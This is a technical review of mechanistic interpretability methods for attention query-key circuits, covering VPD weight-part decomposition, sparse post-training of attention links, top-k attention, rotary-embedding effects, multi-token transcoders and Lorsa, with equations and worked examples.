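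But requiring complete robustness would be too strict. The 100 small contributions might be harmless interference from unrelated computations, and a search tuned to a single text could always exploit them. The evaluation therefore applies the same choice of $r$ to a whole batch of texts, to find systematic flaws. During training, the search carries its values over from one batch to the next.

### From weight parts to query-key pairs

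For a head $h$, the query and key matrices share one formula for turning parts into pairs. Write $\tau$ for the distance between the two tokens and $R_\tau$ for the rotation that rotary position embeddings apply at that distance. Leaving out the remainders, the matrix that compares the two residual stream vectors is

$$W_Q^{h\top} R_\tau W_K^h \approx \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\left(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h\right) V_{K,c'}^\top$$

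Each term pairs one query part with one key part. A part's reading direction $V$ is the same for every head in the layer, while its writing direction $U$ has a separate piece for each head. One pair can therefore act in several heads.

Multiplying a term by the normalised residual stream at both positions gives the data-dependent interaction strength:

$$I_{\text{data}} = (x_t \cdot V_{Q,c})\left(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h\right)(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_s)$$

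These strengths add up to the attention score, apart from the division by $\sqrt{d}$ and the remainders. They play the same role as the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues, but with weight parts in place of features.

The static interaction strength describes a pair without a particular text:

$$I_{\text{static}} = \rho_c\,\rho_{c'}\,\|V_{Q,c}\|\,\|V_{K,c'}\|\left(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^h\right)$$

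Here $\rho$ is 1 or −1, the sign of the part's average activation on tokens where it is important. This sign is the only information that comes from data. To compare heads, Bushnaq and colleagues take each pair's strength, subtract the head's average strength, and divide by the head's standard deviation. The result shows which pairs are strong for a given head, but not how much they change attention.

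For example, a pair might have a static strength of 0.5 before that adjustment. If the query and key residual vectors have components of 6 and 4 along the reading directions, both in the usual direction, the pair adds 12 to the undivided score. If the key component is −4, the pair subtracts 12. A ReLU feature can't change sign this way and is exactly zero on most tokens, whereas a weight part is rarely exactly zero. Nearly every pair therefore contributes to every score. The sparsity comes from the causal importances, which indicate the parts one can ignore.

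### How sparse and how accurate the split was

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. Each layer has six attention heads of 128 dimensions. The team split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts. Of these, 9,972 stayed live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. An average token needed 205 parts across the whole model, or 2.1 per cent of the live ones.

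They report counts for layer 1, the second layer, where 15 query parts and 48 key parts were live. These form 720 pairs, each of which can act in any of the six heads. For comparison, the GPT-2 small mask kept an average of about 2,100 to 4,250 entries per head. However, the models differ, and layer 1 is unusual because it has only 848 live parts in total, while the other layers have 1,943 to 3,709. A VPD pair can also have a different strength at every distance, while an entry in the GPT-2 map has only one value.

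Having few query parts also limits the rank of the comparison. At a fixed distance, a sum over 15 query parts has rank at most 15, so the live parts give each head at most 15 independent comparisons, far fewer than the 128 its dimensions would allow. Storing the live query and key parts takes 63 × 1,536 = 96,768 numbers, about 8 per cent of the count in the two original matrices. For the GPT-2 feature map, the figure was just under half.

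This compactness reduces accuracy. The table shows the model's cross-entropy after replacing all 24 matrices and omitting the remainders. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Cross-entropy | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, others partly removed at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
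| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The supposedly unneeded parts evidently still help, since the model does better with random fractions of them than without them. These figures also combine the errors of attention and MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues don't report how closely the attention patterns match, so we can't directly compare the accuracy of the 720 pairs with that of the GPT-2 mask.

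The comparison between VPD and transcoders covers only MLP layers. VPD's better trade-off there also depended partly on the training objective. When the transcoders were also trained on the model's final output, some of them had a lower loss than VPD. But the loss they added to the original model's was 3 to 20 times as large when they were tested on inputs unlike those in training, such as inputs with errors from earlier replacements. The loss VPD added stayed about the same.

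The number of live parts hardly depended on how many VPD had available. Under a somewhat different definition of live, it stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the total went from half to four times that of the main run. The parts themselves were less stable across random seeds. The closest matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 for each of the two directions, and 0.28 for the rank-one matrices they form. The matrix similarity was 0.01 for untrained parts, while the output directions of ordinary per-layer transcoders reached 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has only one correct decomposition, so they are unsure how much these similarities matter.

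### Attending to the previous token

In layer 1, query part 316 is important on 96.7 per cent of tokens and key part 329 on 99.8 per cent. Each is the largest part in its matrix, and their interaction is strongest at short distances. Their weights are largest in head L1H1, which gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token, but they are also substantial in other heads.

Two parts that are almost always active can still distinguish between positions because rotary embeddings turn different coordinates of a query or key at different speeds. For example, three components that turn by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 radians per position might contribute a total of 3 at distance zero, 2.4 at distance one and −0.5 at distance four. Without rotary embeddings, the softmax would cancel the effect of a key part that has the same activation everywhere.

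Bushnaq and colleagues tested the explanation by ablating query parts one at a time. Of these ablations, only that of part 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, and it did so in every head that had attended to them strongly. But ablating part 316 also removes its interactions with the other 47 key parts. They therefore also subtracted only the contribution of query part 316 paired with key part 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, and this again destroyed the attention to recent tokens. The second test isolates a single pair, unlike the GPT-2 experiments and the steering of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

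The heads involved appear to copy information from largely different parts of the residual stream, although the evidence is weak. If they do, spreading the behaviour over several heads lets the layer pass on more information than a single head could.

### Attending to the last syntax boundary

Query part 316 also interacts with key part 119, which is important on 16 per cent of tokens. These are mainly punctuation, brackets and newlines, but also include words such as "the" and "and". The interaction tends to be stronger at longer distances, and its range varies between heads. L1H4 can attend to boundaries many tokens back, while L1H2 attends weakly, and only to very recent ones.

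Because the query part is almost always active, the pair acts much like the query-bias term in the earlier algebra. A query feature that is active nearly everywhere could have the same effect in a feature map.

Most of the evidence for this pair is observational and comes from its contributions to attention on a range of prompts. A separate study of bracket closing adds some support. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Pruning to the parts needed for this prediction left layer 1 with one query part at "v" (316) and two key parts at "<" (329 and 119). Removing the layer's attention output parts at "v" from the original model lowered the probability to 0.015. The prediction therefore needs the layer's attention, but this ablation doesn't separate the effect of the boundary pair from that of the previous-token pair.

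### One query part with two partners

Query part 308 activates strongly on copula verbs such as "is" and "seems", which link a subject to a description. But it is usually important only when the verb follows a word such as "it", "there" or "here". It is mostly unimportant after "she" or "they", even when its activation is high.

Its two main partners explain the difference. Key part 218 responds to "it", and key part 485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3 and weaker in L1H5. However active the query part is, it has little influence on attention unless a matching key appears earlier in the text.

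The two pairs overlap, but in "make it probable", the pair with part 218 directs attention to "it" and the pair with part 485 does not. The detector is also crude, since a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues report no ablation of either pair in this case.

These two pairs also show how the number of pairs can exceed the number of comparisons. In one head at a fixed distance, both terms share the direction $V_{Q,308}$, so their sum is a rank-one product of $V_{Q,308}$ and a weighted mix of the two key directions. But the weights in the mix can differ between heads and distances, so listing the two key directions separately is still informative.

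### Compared with masking a feature map

The GPT-2 mask is trained directly for few query-key pairs and judged by the attention pattern, while VPD is trained for few parts per token and judged by the error at the model's output. VPD could therefore discard parts that change the attention pattern but not the predictions. However, its parts and remainders add up exactly to the original weights, whereas transcoders only approximate the queries and keys.

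Any sparsity among VPD's pairs is an empirical observation. All 720 pairs in layer 1 can have nonzero strengths, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't report what share of the attention scores the strongest pairs explain. They do say that the vast majority of attention scores in the layer seem to involve at least one part that is almost always active. Only 62 of the 720 pairs include one of these parts (316 or 329), so the interactions appear to be concentrated. A researcher could measure how concentrated they are by training a mask on the 720 pairs.

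VPD's main challenge to learned masks comes from its ablation tests. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the fewest parts that predict "her" with all the others removed. Six were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. But an adversarial search over partial ablations of the other parts could then push the probability below 0.0005. When the pruning included such a search, 150 parts remained, and the probability under adversarial ablation was 0.443.

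They argue that the same problem probably affects any small set found with a mask without an adversarial search. When announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues called adversarial ablation "pretty important" for identifying the parts that matter. Wynroe and Sharkey did not test their mask this way, so some combinations of the feature pairs it discarded might change the attention pattern considerably. However, some of the 150 parts may matter only under ablations that nobody would perform in practice.

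VPD also does not settle which account is simplest. Its penalties are meant to produce a short description of the parameters that an input uses. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Some parts still seemed to serve two unrelated purposes, depending on the sign of their activation.

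### Limits of the decomposition

The decomposition is only moderately robust. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 with 20 steps of adversarial search, 3.84 with 80 and 40.2 with 320. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could improve this, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Robustness matters for combining explanations of different texts, because parts that look irrelevant on one text may be necessary on another, and keeping both sets shouldn't change either prediction.

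All three attention case studies come from layer 1. The researchers suspect that this layer's decomposition is "somewhat pathological", partly because its MLP parts interact unusually often. The small number of query and key parts might therefore not be typical of other layers, let alone larger models.

The method also can't reliably group the query and key parts that work together. Its clustering step combines parts that are often important at the same token position, but a query part and the key part it works with usually act at different positions. Bushnaq and colleagues give induction heads as an example of a mechanism this step could miss.

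## What happens when the penalty is placed on links between tokens?

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (first posted in December 2025, revised in 2026), Draye, Lei and colleagues fine-tune language models with a penalty on token links, the connections between two positions in one head. This changes the model so that there is less to explain, whereas the GPT-2 mask and VPD are meant to explain a model without changing it. After training, fewer than one in 200 links remain, and the models predict text almost as well as before.

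In a toy example from the paper, two small transformers, each with four layers and one head per layer, learned to add two-digit numbers, one with the penalty and one without. Both gave correct sums, but the model without the penalty spread information about each token over all the positions. In the model with the penalty, each digit of the answer attended to the digits it had to add in the first layer, and to the carry in the second layer only when there was one.

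### A gate on every link

The softmax never gives a key a weight of exactly zero, so every link lets some information through. An L1 penalty on the weights wouldn't help, because for each attending token they always add up to one. Draye and colleagues therefore give each link a random gate, which is either open (1) or closed (0):

$$G_{ts} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\text{sigmoid}(q_t \cdot k_s)\big)$$

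The sigmoid of the dot product is the probability that the gate is open. The head computes its attention pattern $A$ as usual and multiplies each weight by its gate. It then adds up the value vectors $v_s$, which hold the information it copies:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} G_{ts}\, A_{ts}\, v_s$$

The penalty is the expected number of open gates:

$$\mathbb{E}|G| = \sum_t \sum_{s \le t} \text{sigmoid}(q_t \cdot k_s)$$

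Louizos and colleagues gave each gate a learned probability that was the same for every input. A gate on a link between tokens has no parameters of its own, so whether it opens depends on the text. To get a gradient, training uses the sampled 0 or 1 in the forward pass and the slope of a smooth approximation in the backward pass.

The head doesn't rescale the remaining weights after gating, so they no longer have to add up to one. If all the gates for a token are closed, the head copies nothing, so it no longer needs to attend to the start token by default. Some of the links that training removes are probably to that token.

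Adding the same amount to every score can also change the gates, though it doesn't affect the softmax. In the earlier two-key example, subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the attention pattern unchanged but lowers key B's score from 1 to −1. In a head with 64 dimensions, the dot product is eight times the score, so key B's dot product falls from 8 to −8, and the probability that its gate is open falls from 0.9997 to 0.0003. The terms with the key bias, which cancel in an ordinary head without rotary embeddings, can therefore determine which links stay open in a retrained one, and a feature map for such a model would have to include them.

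#### Links and paths

The gates come from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a transformer that predicts how the objects in a scene will change, and in which a link is supposed to mean that one object affects another. Lei and colleagues argue that ordinary attention weights don't reliably show which objects affect others. If only one object matters, a model can predict well even if irrelevant objects receive more weight, as long as the relevant object's weight isn't zero. Removing links with low weights could then drop the right link and keep the wrong ones.

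SPARTAN's penalty counts paths through all the layers, because information can travel from one token to another through a third. The language-model version counts only the links within each layer. Suppose ten tokens each send information to an eleventh in one layer, and in the next layer the eleventh passes it on to ten later tokens. This takes only 20 links but creates 120 paths. Each of the last ten tokens depends on all of the first ten, so having few links doesn't guarantee that each token depends on few others.

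### Holding the loss at a target

With a fixed penalty strength, SPARTAN was hard to tune, and a high strength removed every connection. Lei and colleagues therefore minimised the number of connections subject to a limit on the error. Draye and colleagues do the same for language models. They require the cross-entropy $L$ to stay at or below a target $\tau$, usually close to the original model's loss:

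$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}|G_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $l$ for the layer. Training turns this into a single objective with a multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\, \min_\theta \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|G_l| + \lambda\,(L - \tau)\Big]$$

In this formula $\lambda$ multiplies the error, whereas in the earlier sections it was the strength of the penalty. Training updates $\theta$ and $\lambda$ in turn. While the loss is above the target, $\lambda$ rises and accuracy takes priority. Once the loss is below the target, $\lambda$ falls and the penalty closes more gates. When one model's loss jumped about a quarter of the way through training, the pressure to remove links eased automatically until the model recovered.

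A strict target slows training, while a looser one speeds it up but risks harming the model. Draye and colleagues also added a term that keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's, which made training more stable.

### How many links remain

They retrained GPT-2 small with a target loss of 3.50, up from 3.48, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with a target of 2.29, up from 2.25. Both finished within 0.01 of their targets. An increase of 0.04 means the model gives the actual next token about 4 per cent less probability on average (as a geometric mean), so OLMo's predictions became slightly worse, though it largely kept its performance on a range of standard benchmarks.

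The retrained GPT-2 uses 0.22 per cent of its links and the retrained OLMo uses 0.44 per cent. The paper doesn't specify whether these are shares of all pairs of positions or only of the links a token can have, which are to itself and earlier tokens. The table shows the number of links per head under both readings, for the sequence lengths used in training.

| | GPT-2 small | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
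| Tokens in a sequence | 64 | 512 |
| Possible links per head | 2,080 | 131,328 |
| Links kept, as a share of possible links | 4.6 (0.07 per token) | 578 (1.1 per token) |
| Links kept, as a share of all pairs of positions | 9.0 (0.14 per token) | 1,153 (2.3 per token) |

On either reading, a head in the retrained GPT-2 copies nothing for most tokens. But the model has 144 heads, so even on the lower count a token has about ten links in total. The GPT-2 figure also comes from texts of only 64 tokens, where a head can rarely copy information from as far back as it might in a longer document.

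### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then tested whether fewer links make it easier to find the parts of a model that perform a task. For each task they used pairs of prompts, such as "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" and the same sentence with 1301. In the first, the model should continue with a number above 63. To rank the components, they replaced the values of one at a time with those from the altered prompt, a method called resample ablation, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked components that preserved 90 per cent of this preference when they ablated all the others.

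In one task, the model sees a string of letters, a comma and the same string without its last letter, and has to supply the missing letter. The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for this and the retrained model needed 9. Those 9 heads showed the familiar pattern of induction heads. When the researchers ranked individual links instead of heads, the retrained models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer links than the originals, depending on the model and the task. For OLMo they used harder tasks, including longer versions of the name task and filling in a Python function's documentation.

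Some of the difference may come from the test, because replacing one component at a time underrates redundant heads. If the original model has more of these, its circuit looks larger than necessary. The researchers also tried zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit, so a comparison may use a different ablation for each model. Zero ablation probably suits the retrained models better, since their heads already copy nothing for many tokens.

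The results above rank components separately for each prompt. The one exception to the pattern was that the retrained GPT-2 needed more heads than the original to compare years when scores were averaged over many prompts of that task. The researchers suspect that it uses different circuits for different years. A model can therefore be simpler on each prompt but harder to describe as a whole.

### A different model

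Sparse post-training changes the model's weights, so the circuits it reveals belong to the new model, whereas a mask on a feature map describes the original model, even if inaccurately. The changes extend beyond the queries and keys. For GPT-2, Draye and colleagues retrained every weight on at least 20 billion tokens of text. For OLMo, they used LoRA, which adds a trainable low-rank matrix to each selected weight matrix, in both the MLPs and attention. Barez and colleagues list the need to fine-tune a trained model as the method's main limitation.

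Draye and colleagues argue that ordinary training gives a model no reason to use simple algorithms, so even perfect tools might uncover a computation too complicated for anyone to understand. If a simpler model performs as well, researchers can study it or use it in place of the original. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* follows similar reasoning but trains models to have sparse weights, and reports circuits simple enough to explain in terms of individual neurons.

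This is a good argument for someone willing to run the retrained model, but a weaker one for someone who wants to understand the original, because two models can make similar predictions in different ways. The two networks that learned addition did this, although they were trained separately. Draye and colleagues also take their results to suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant. The results show that a model can do without most links after retraining, but the original may still have used them, because training can move work from one link to another.

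*SpargeAttention2* (2026) reports that fine-tuning with sparse attention made the attention weights more concentrated in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images or video. For example, if a token's weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, keeping only the largest discards 0.4 of the attention. If training changes the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it discards only 0.2. The number of links that is enough after training is therefore likely to be too low for the model before training.

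*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* gives the most direct evidence on whether the original mechanism survives, in an appendix that compares circuits. The original and retrained models shared 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads, but only 5 to 10 per cent of their important links. With heads matched at random, the overlap in links was 2 to 5 per cent. So the retrained model relies on some of the same heads, but mostly on different links within them. The overlap in heads is less impressive when more heads are compared, because more overlap is then expected by chance. Two random sets of 10 out of 144 heads would share 7 per cent on average, while two random sets of 61 would share 42 per cent.

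A circuit found in the retrained model is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about the original model. One could test it by keeping only the corresponding heads and links in the original and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### From links back to features

Like an attention weight, an open gate shows that a head copied something from one token to another, but not why. The gate depends on the same dot product as the attention score, so hundreds of feature pairs can still contribute to it. Because the penalty counts only links, making a link depend on fewer pairs doesn't lower it.

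It can also be unclear what a link carries. Meister, Lazov and colleagues point out in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* that attention usually acts on a model's internal vectors, which may contain information from anywhere in the text. On three text classification tasks, they found only a weak relationship between the input words and the internal vectors at the same positions, whether or not attention was sparse. A single link to the word "Mary" could therefore carry information about other words.

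Sparse links do reduce the number of places to look for features. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders, whose features read the input of one MLP and help predict the outputs of that MLP and later ones. They used these features to build attribution graphs, in which each edge represents one feature's direct influence on another. When the two features are at different positions, that influence has to pass through attention, often through many heads and links at once. In the retrained model, an edge depended on 16.1 times fewer token links.

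One of their examples is the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is "', which the model should complete with "small". Only a few heads carried most of the information from "large" to the final quotation mark, and they attended almost exclusively to "large". The researchers could use the sparse links to choose which head and which two tokens to examine, but to explain the link they still had to split the queries and keys into features, much as Kamath and colleagues do for ordinary models. In head L8H6, the key side depended mainly on features for large size and for opposites.

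### Keeping the top links instead

A simpler way to limit links is top-$k$ attention, which keeps the $k$ highest-scoring keys for each attending token and discards the rest. It needs no retraining, so its results apply to the original model. Draye and colleagues reject it for interpretability because they say it breaks a trained model's performance. They add that a small $k$ removes necessary links, a large $k$ leaves too many to interpret, and every token gets the same number of links regardless of how many it needs.

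Other experiments suggest that the first objection is too strong. In *Kascade* (2025), keeping only the 2.5 per cent of tokens with the highest attention weights didn't reduce the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a test that requires combining facts from several documents. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) tested three Llama models on a few tasks that depend on factual knowledge. None improved with more than 15 keys per token, and the most recent model needed only 10. These tests measure whether the final answer is right, which may be less sensitive than measuring cross-entropy on every token of ordinary text.

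Ten keys per token is also far more than the retrained models use. In a 512-token sequence, it is about 3.9 per cent of the possible links, roughly nine times OLMo's share if that share counts only possible links. Trained models may therefore tolerate a limit of ten links per token in each head but not a limit of one.

The objection to a fixed number of links per token is strongest for GPT-2. Setting $k = 1$ would keep 64 of the 2,080 possible links in each head, or 3.1 per cent, which is 14 times what the retrained model uses. For OLMo, $k = 1$ would keep 0.39 per cent, slightly less than the 0.44 per cent left after retraining. Top-$k$ attention could therefore keep about as many links as the retrained OLMo, but it couldn't give some tokens several links and others none. Measuring the original OLMo's loss with top-$k$ attention at each $k$ would help distinguish how many links the model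 needs from how many it learned to do without during retraining.

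## What do the retained pairs leave unexplained?

A mask can closely reproduce an attention pattern and still leave out much of the explanation. The missing parts involve token positions, other heads, and the information those heads copy. The list of pairs also depends on the dictionary used, and the size of the feature map limits which models the method can be used on.

### Meaning mixed with position

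GPT-2 small adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, so a feature found there can depend on a token's position as well as its meaning. A dictionary might have one feature for names near the start of a text and another for names later on. The mask would then keep two pairs that mean the same thing.

A commenter on the GPT-2 mask worried that the dictionary's features might mix position with meaning, and suggested calculating how much of the variance in each feature's activation is explained by the token's position. Shares close to 0 or 100 per cent would mean that the dictionary separates the two. The discussion contains no results from this check. A stronger remedy, also proposed there, is to run the model twice with randomly shifted position encodings and train the dictionary to predict one run's queries and keys from the other's. This should remove absolute position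 from the features, and a separate term could then represent the distance between tokens.

### What rotary embeddings change

Models with rotary embeddings don't add position to the residual stream, which should make it easier to find features for meaning alone. Instead, they group the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and turn each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. As *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) explains, position then affects the score only through the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. An entry of the feature map becomes

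$$M_{ij}(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} r_m \cos(\omega_m \tau + \varphi_m)$$

where $\omega_m$ is the speed at which coordinate pair $m$ turns, and $r_m$ and $\varphi_m$ depend on the two feature vectors. If an entry were simply $2\cos(0.5\tau)$, the feature pair would add 2 to the score at distance zero, about 0.1 at distance three and about −2 at distance six. A single multiplier can keep or remove this whole curve, but it can't record that the pair matters only at short distances. In a head with 128 dimensions, the full curve takes 128 numbers instead of one.

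Rotary embeddings also bring back the key-bias terms, which the softmax would otherwise cancel. A query feature's interaction with the key bias becomes

$$a_i\,\frac{u_i^\top R_\tau\,\beta_K}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R_\tau$ is the rotation for distance $\tau$, so each key receives a different amount. In the earlier two-key example, the scores of 3.2 and 1.0 gave weights of 0.90 and 0.10. Suppose key A is four tokens back, key B is one token back, and the query's interaction with the key bias is $1.5\cos(0.5\tau)$. Key A's score falls by 0.62 and key B's rises by 1.32, which changes the weights to 0.56 and 0.44.

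The product of the two biases doesn't cancel either. It makes the head favor certain distances regardless of the text. A mask for a model with rotary embeddings has to include both kinds of term, or it may approximate them with feature pairs that the head doesn't use. This is true even if the head itself has no biases, because a transcoder usually has an output bias.

#### Keeping one fixed comparison

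Franco and colleagues proposed a way to keep a single matrix for each head by moving the bias and the rotation into the token vectors. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* summarises the derivation. For the query side, it defines

$$c_Q = W_Q^{+} b_Q, \qquad N_t^Q = W_Q^{+} R_t W_Q$$

where $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$ and $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a matrix that reverses $W_Q$ as far as possible. Adding $c_Q$ to the residual stream vector has the same effect on the query as adding the bias later. Similarly, multiplying by $N_t^Q$ before $W_Q$ has the same effect as rotating the query afterwards. With matching definitions for the key, the score becomes

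$$e_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,\big[N_t^Q(x_t + c_Q)\big]^\top \Omega\,\big[N_s^K(x_s + c_K)\big]$$

The matrix $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ is now the same at every position, so one singular value decomposition per head is enough.

The derivation requires both weight matrices to have full rank and a numerically stable pseudoinverse. One measure of stability is the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. This ratio was below 1,000 in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and usually much lower.

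This simplifies the calculation, but a feature pair's contribution still depends on distance. The rotation now acts on the feature vectors, so substituting two features into the formula gives the same curve as before. This isn't a problem when tracing a single prompt, as Franco and colleagues do, because the positions are known. A list that covers all texts is more useful if it reports each pair's strength at several distances, as Bushnaq and colleagues do for weight parts.

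### Behaviours that span several heads

The feature map lists pairs separately for each head, but one head may do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues found that the head linking the two parts of a year also links parts of long words, such as "ability" to "interpret". The same head attends from one line break to an earlier one. Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three behaviours. Several heads can also share one behaviour, which researchers call attention superposition.

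Jermyn and colleagues tested for this with multi-token transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream at every position. An encoder first computes the activation $z_f(s)$ of each feature $f$ at each token. The feature then moves between tokens according to its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns:

$$B^f_{ts} = \sum_h w_{fh}\,A^h_{ts} + w_{f0}\,\mathbb{1}[t=s]$$

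The learned weights $w_{fh}$ determine how much the feature uses each head. The last term lets a feature act on a token without moving information between positions. The feature adds its decoder vector, multiplied by $\sum_s B^f_{ts}\,z_f(s)$, to the output at position $t$.

Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on layers of an 18-layer model. Many features were interpretable, including one that attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. When they tied each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features (L0) to reach the same squared error. The single-head features also linked seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. They treated this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. Any restriction should reduce accuracy somewhat, so the decline in feature quality may be the more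 informative result.

A feature map can show that several heads share a feature pair, as L10H0 and L10H7 in GPT-2 small do for names, but not whether those heads combine to move one piece of information. Multi-token transcoders can suggest such combinations, but they don't explain the attention patterns, which they take from the original heads.

#### Heads in different layers

A behaviour may also extend over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, separately and together. For the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. However, if both layers carry the same features, the joint autoencoder can count each feature once instead of twice, which alone would explain a saving of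 up to half.

A correct pair can explain a head's attention score without showing where the paired features came from, and finding that out may require tracing an earlier head. In a text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The strongest pair matched an Ivory Coast query feature with a Zambia key feature. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The word "a" had the Zambia feature because an earlier head had copied it from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

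### What a head copies

Masks on the feature map explain only the QK circuit. The OV circuit, which determines what a head copies, is easier to decompose because it has no softmax and doesn't multiply two vectors that both depend on the text. Combining the two explanations is harder if the reason a head attends to a token is linked to the information it copies.

In one of two tests for such a link, Jermyn and colleagues compared multi-token transcoder features with ordinary autoencoder features. For each feature, they used the head that moved it most on a given text. The transcoder features looked only somewhat cleaner, which the team considered weak evidence of a link.

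In the other comparison, an autoencoder alone determined the features, and a separate decoder learned to move each one through one head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of transcoders that jointly learned what to move and how to move it. The autoencoder's version had somewhat lower error when very few features were active, but did similarly or substantially worse elsewhere. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that the two circuits are likely coupled and that researchers should study them together.

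Two of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined suggest that the link between what makes a head attend and what it copies isn't always close. The rhyme-matching head attends by comparing sounds, but then copies a line break just as an ordinary induction head would. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also copies whatever content it attends to, although what makes it attend varies between tasks. A list of feature pairs and a simple description of the copying may be enough to explain heads like these.

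### Replacing the attention layer with Lorsa

He and colleagues decompose both circuits at once with Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which trains a replacement for the whole attention layer. It has thousands of small heads, or units, that each copy a single number. For unit $h$ at position $t$, this number is

$$z^h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{ts}\,(w_V^h \cdot x_s)$$

and the unit adds $z^h_t\,w_O^h$ to the layer's output, where $w_V^h$ and $w_O^h$ are the single directions it reads and writes. Only the units with the largest values of $z$ are active on a token. Training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output, so the limit on active units takes the place of a sparsity penalty.

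| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |

Lorsa recovered known types of head, including induction heads and name movers, often in more specialised forms. For example, one unit performed induction only for the word "you". On the prompt "36 + 62 =" in Llama, three units fetched the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The later conference version by He and colleagues also reports induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

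In an automated test on Pythia-160M, Lorsa units were more interpretable than autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and less interpretable in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. About half the units drew mainly on one original head, a quarter on two, and the rest on three or more, although the paper's main text puts the share that span several heads at only about 25 per cent. Because Lorsa trains on the heads' combined output, its training does not favour keeping each unit within one head, so some of the spread across heads may come from the method.

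Lorsa simplifies the copying of information much more than the choice of where to attend. He et al. wanted to compare queries and keys along a single dimension, but performance fell sharply when they used fewer dimensions than the original heads. So they kept the full number and let 64 units in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, share each set of query and key weights. They acknowledge that this sharing makes it doubtful whether the units can be understood independently.

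The shared weights also differ from the original ones. Lorsa left 12.4 per cent of the output's variance unexplained when the original query and key weights were held fixed, compared with 11.3 per cent when it learned its own weights from a random start. The difference is small, but it means Lorsa's attention patterns don't necessarily describe the original heads.

Explaining a Lorsa unit's attention still requires feature pairs. In a two-layer model, He and colleagues combined Lorsa with transcoders, looked for the strongest feature pairs and obtained a clear diagram of induction. According to the release notes of OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, a software package for training such dictionaries, the group extended this combination to what it calls Complete Replacement Models in February 2026. Neuronpedia offers them for Qwen3-1.7B.

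Most Lorsa units never become active, which wastes much of the computation. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) suggests that this is partly because the random starting weights aren't aligned with the lower-dimensional subspace where attention outputs mostly lie. Starting Lorsa within that subspace, with query and key weights taken from the original heads, sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved the reconstruction.

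### When features split

The number of feature pairs also depends on how finely the dictionary divides concepts. Suppose one query feature for "a name should come next" interacts with one key feature for names and adds 3 to the score. In a larger dictionary, the query feature might split into versions for verbs, prepositions and titles, and the key feature into versions for first names, surnames and nicknames. If the head treats all the versions alike, the map now has nine entries of 3:

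| | First names | Surnames | Nicknames |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a verb | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After a preposition | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After a title | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the nine pairs is active for any two tokens, so the attention pattern stays the same, but the number of retained pairs is nine times as high.

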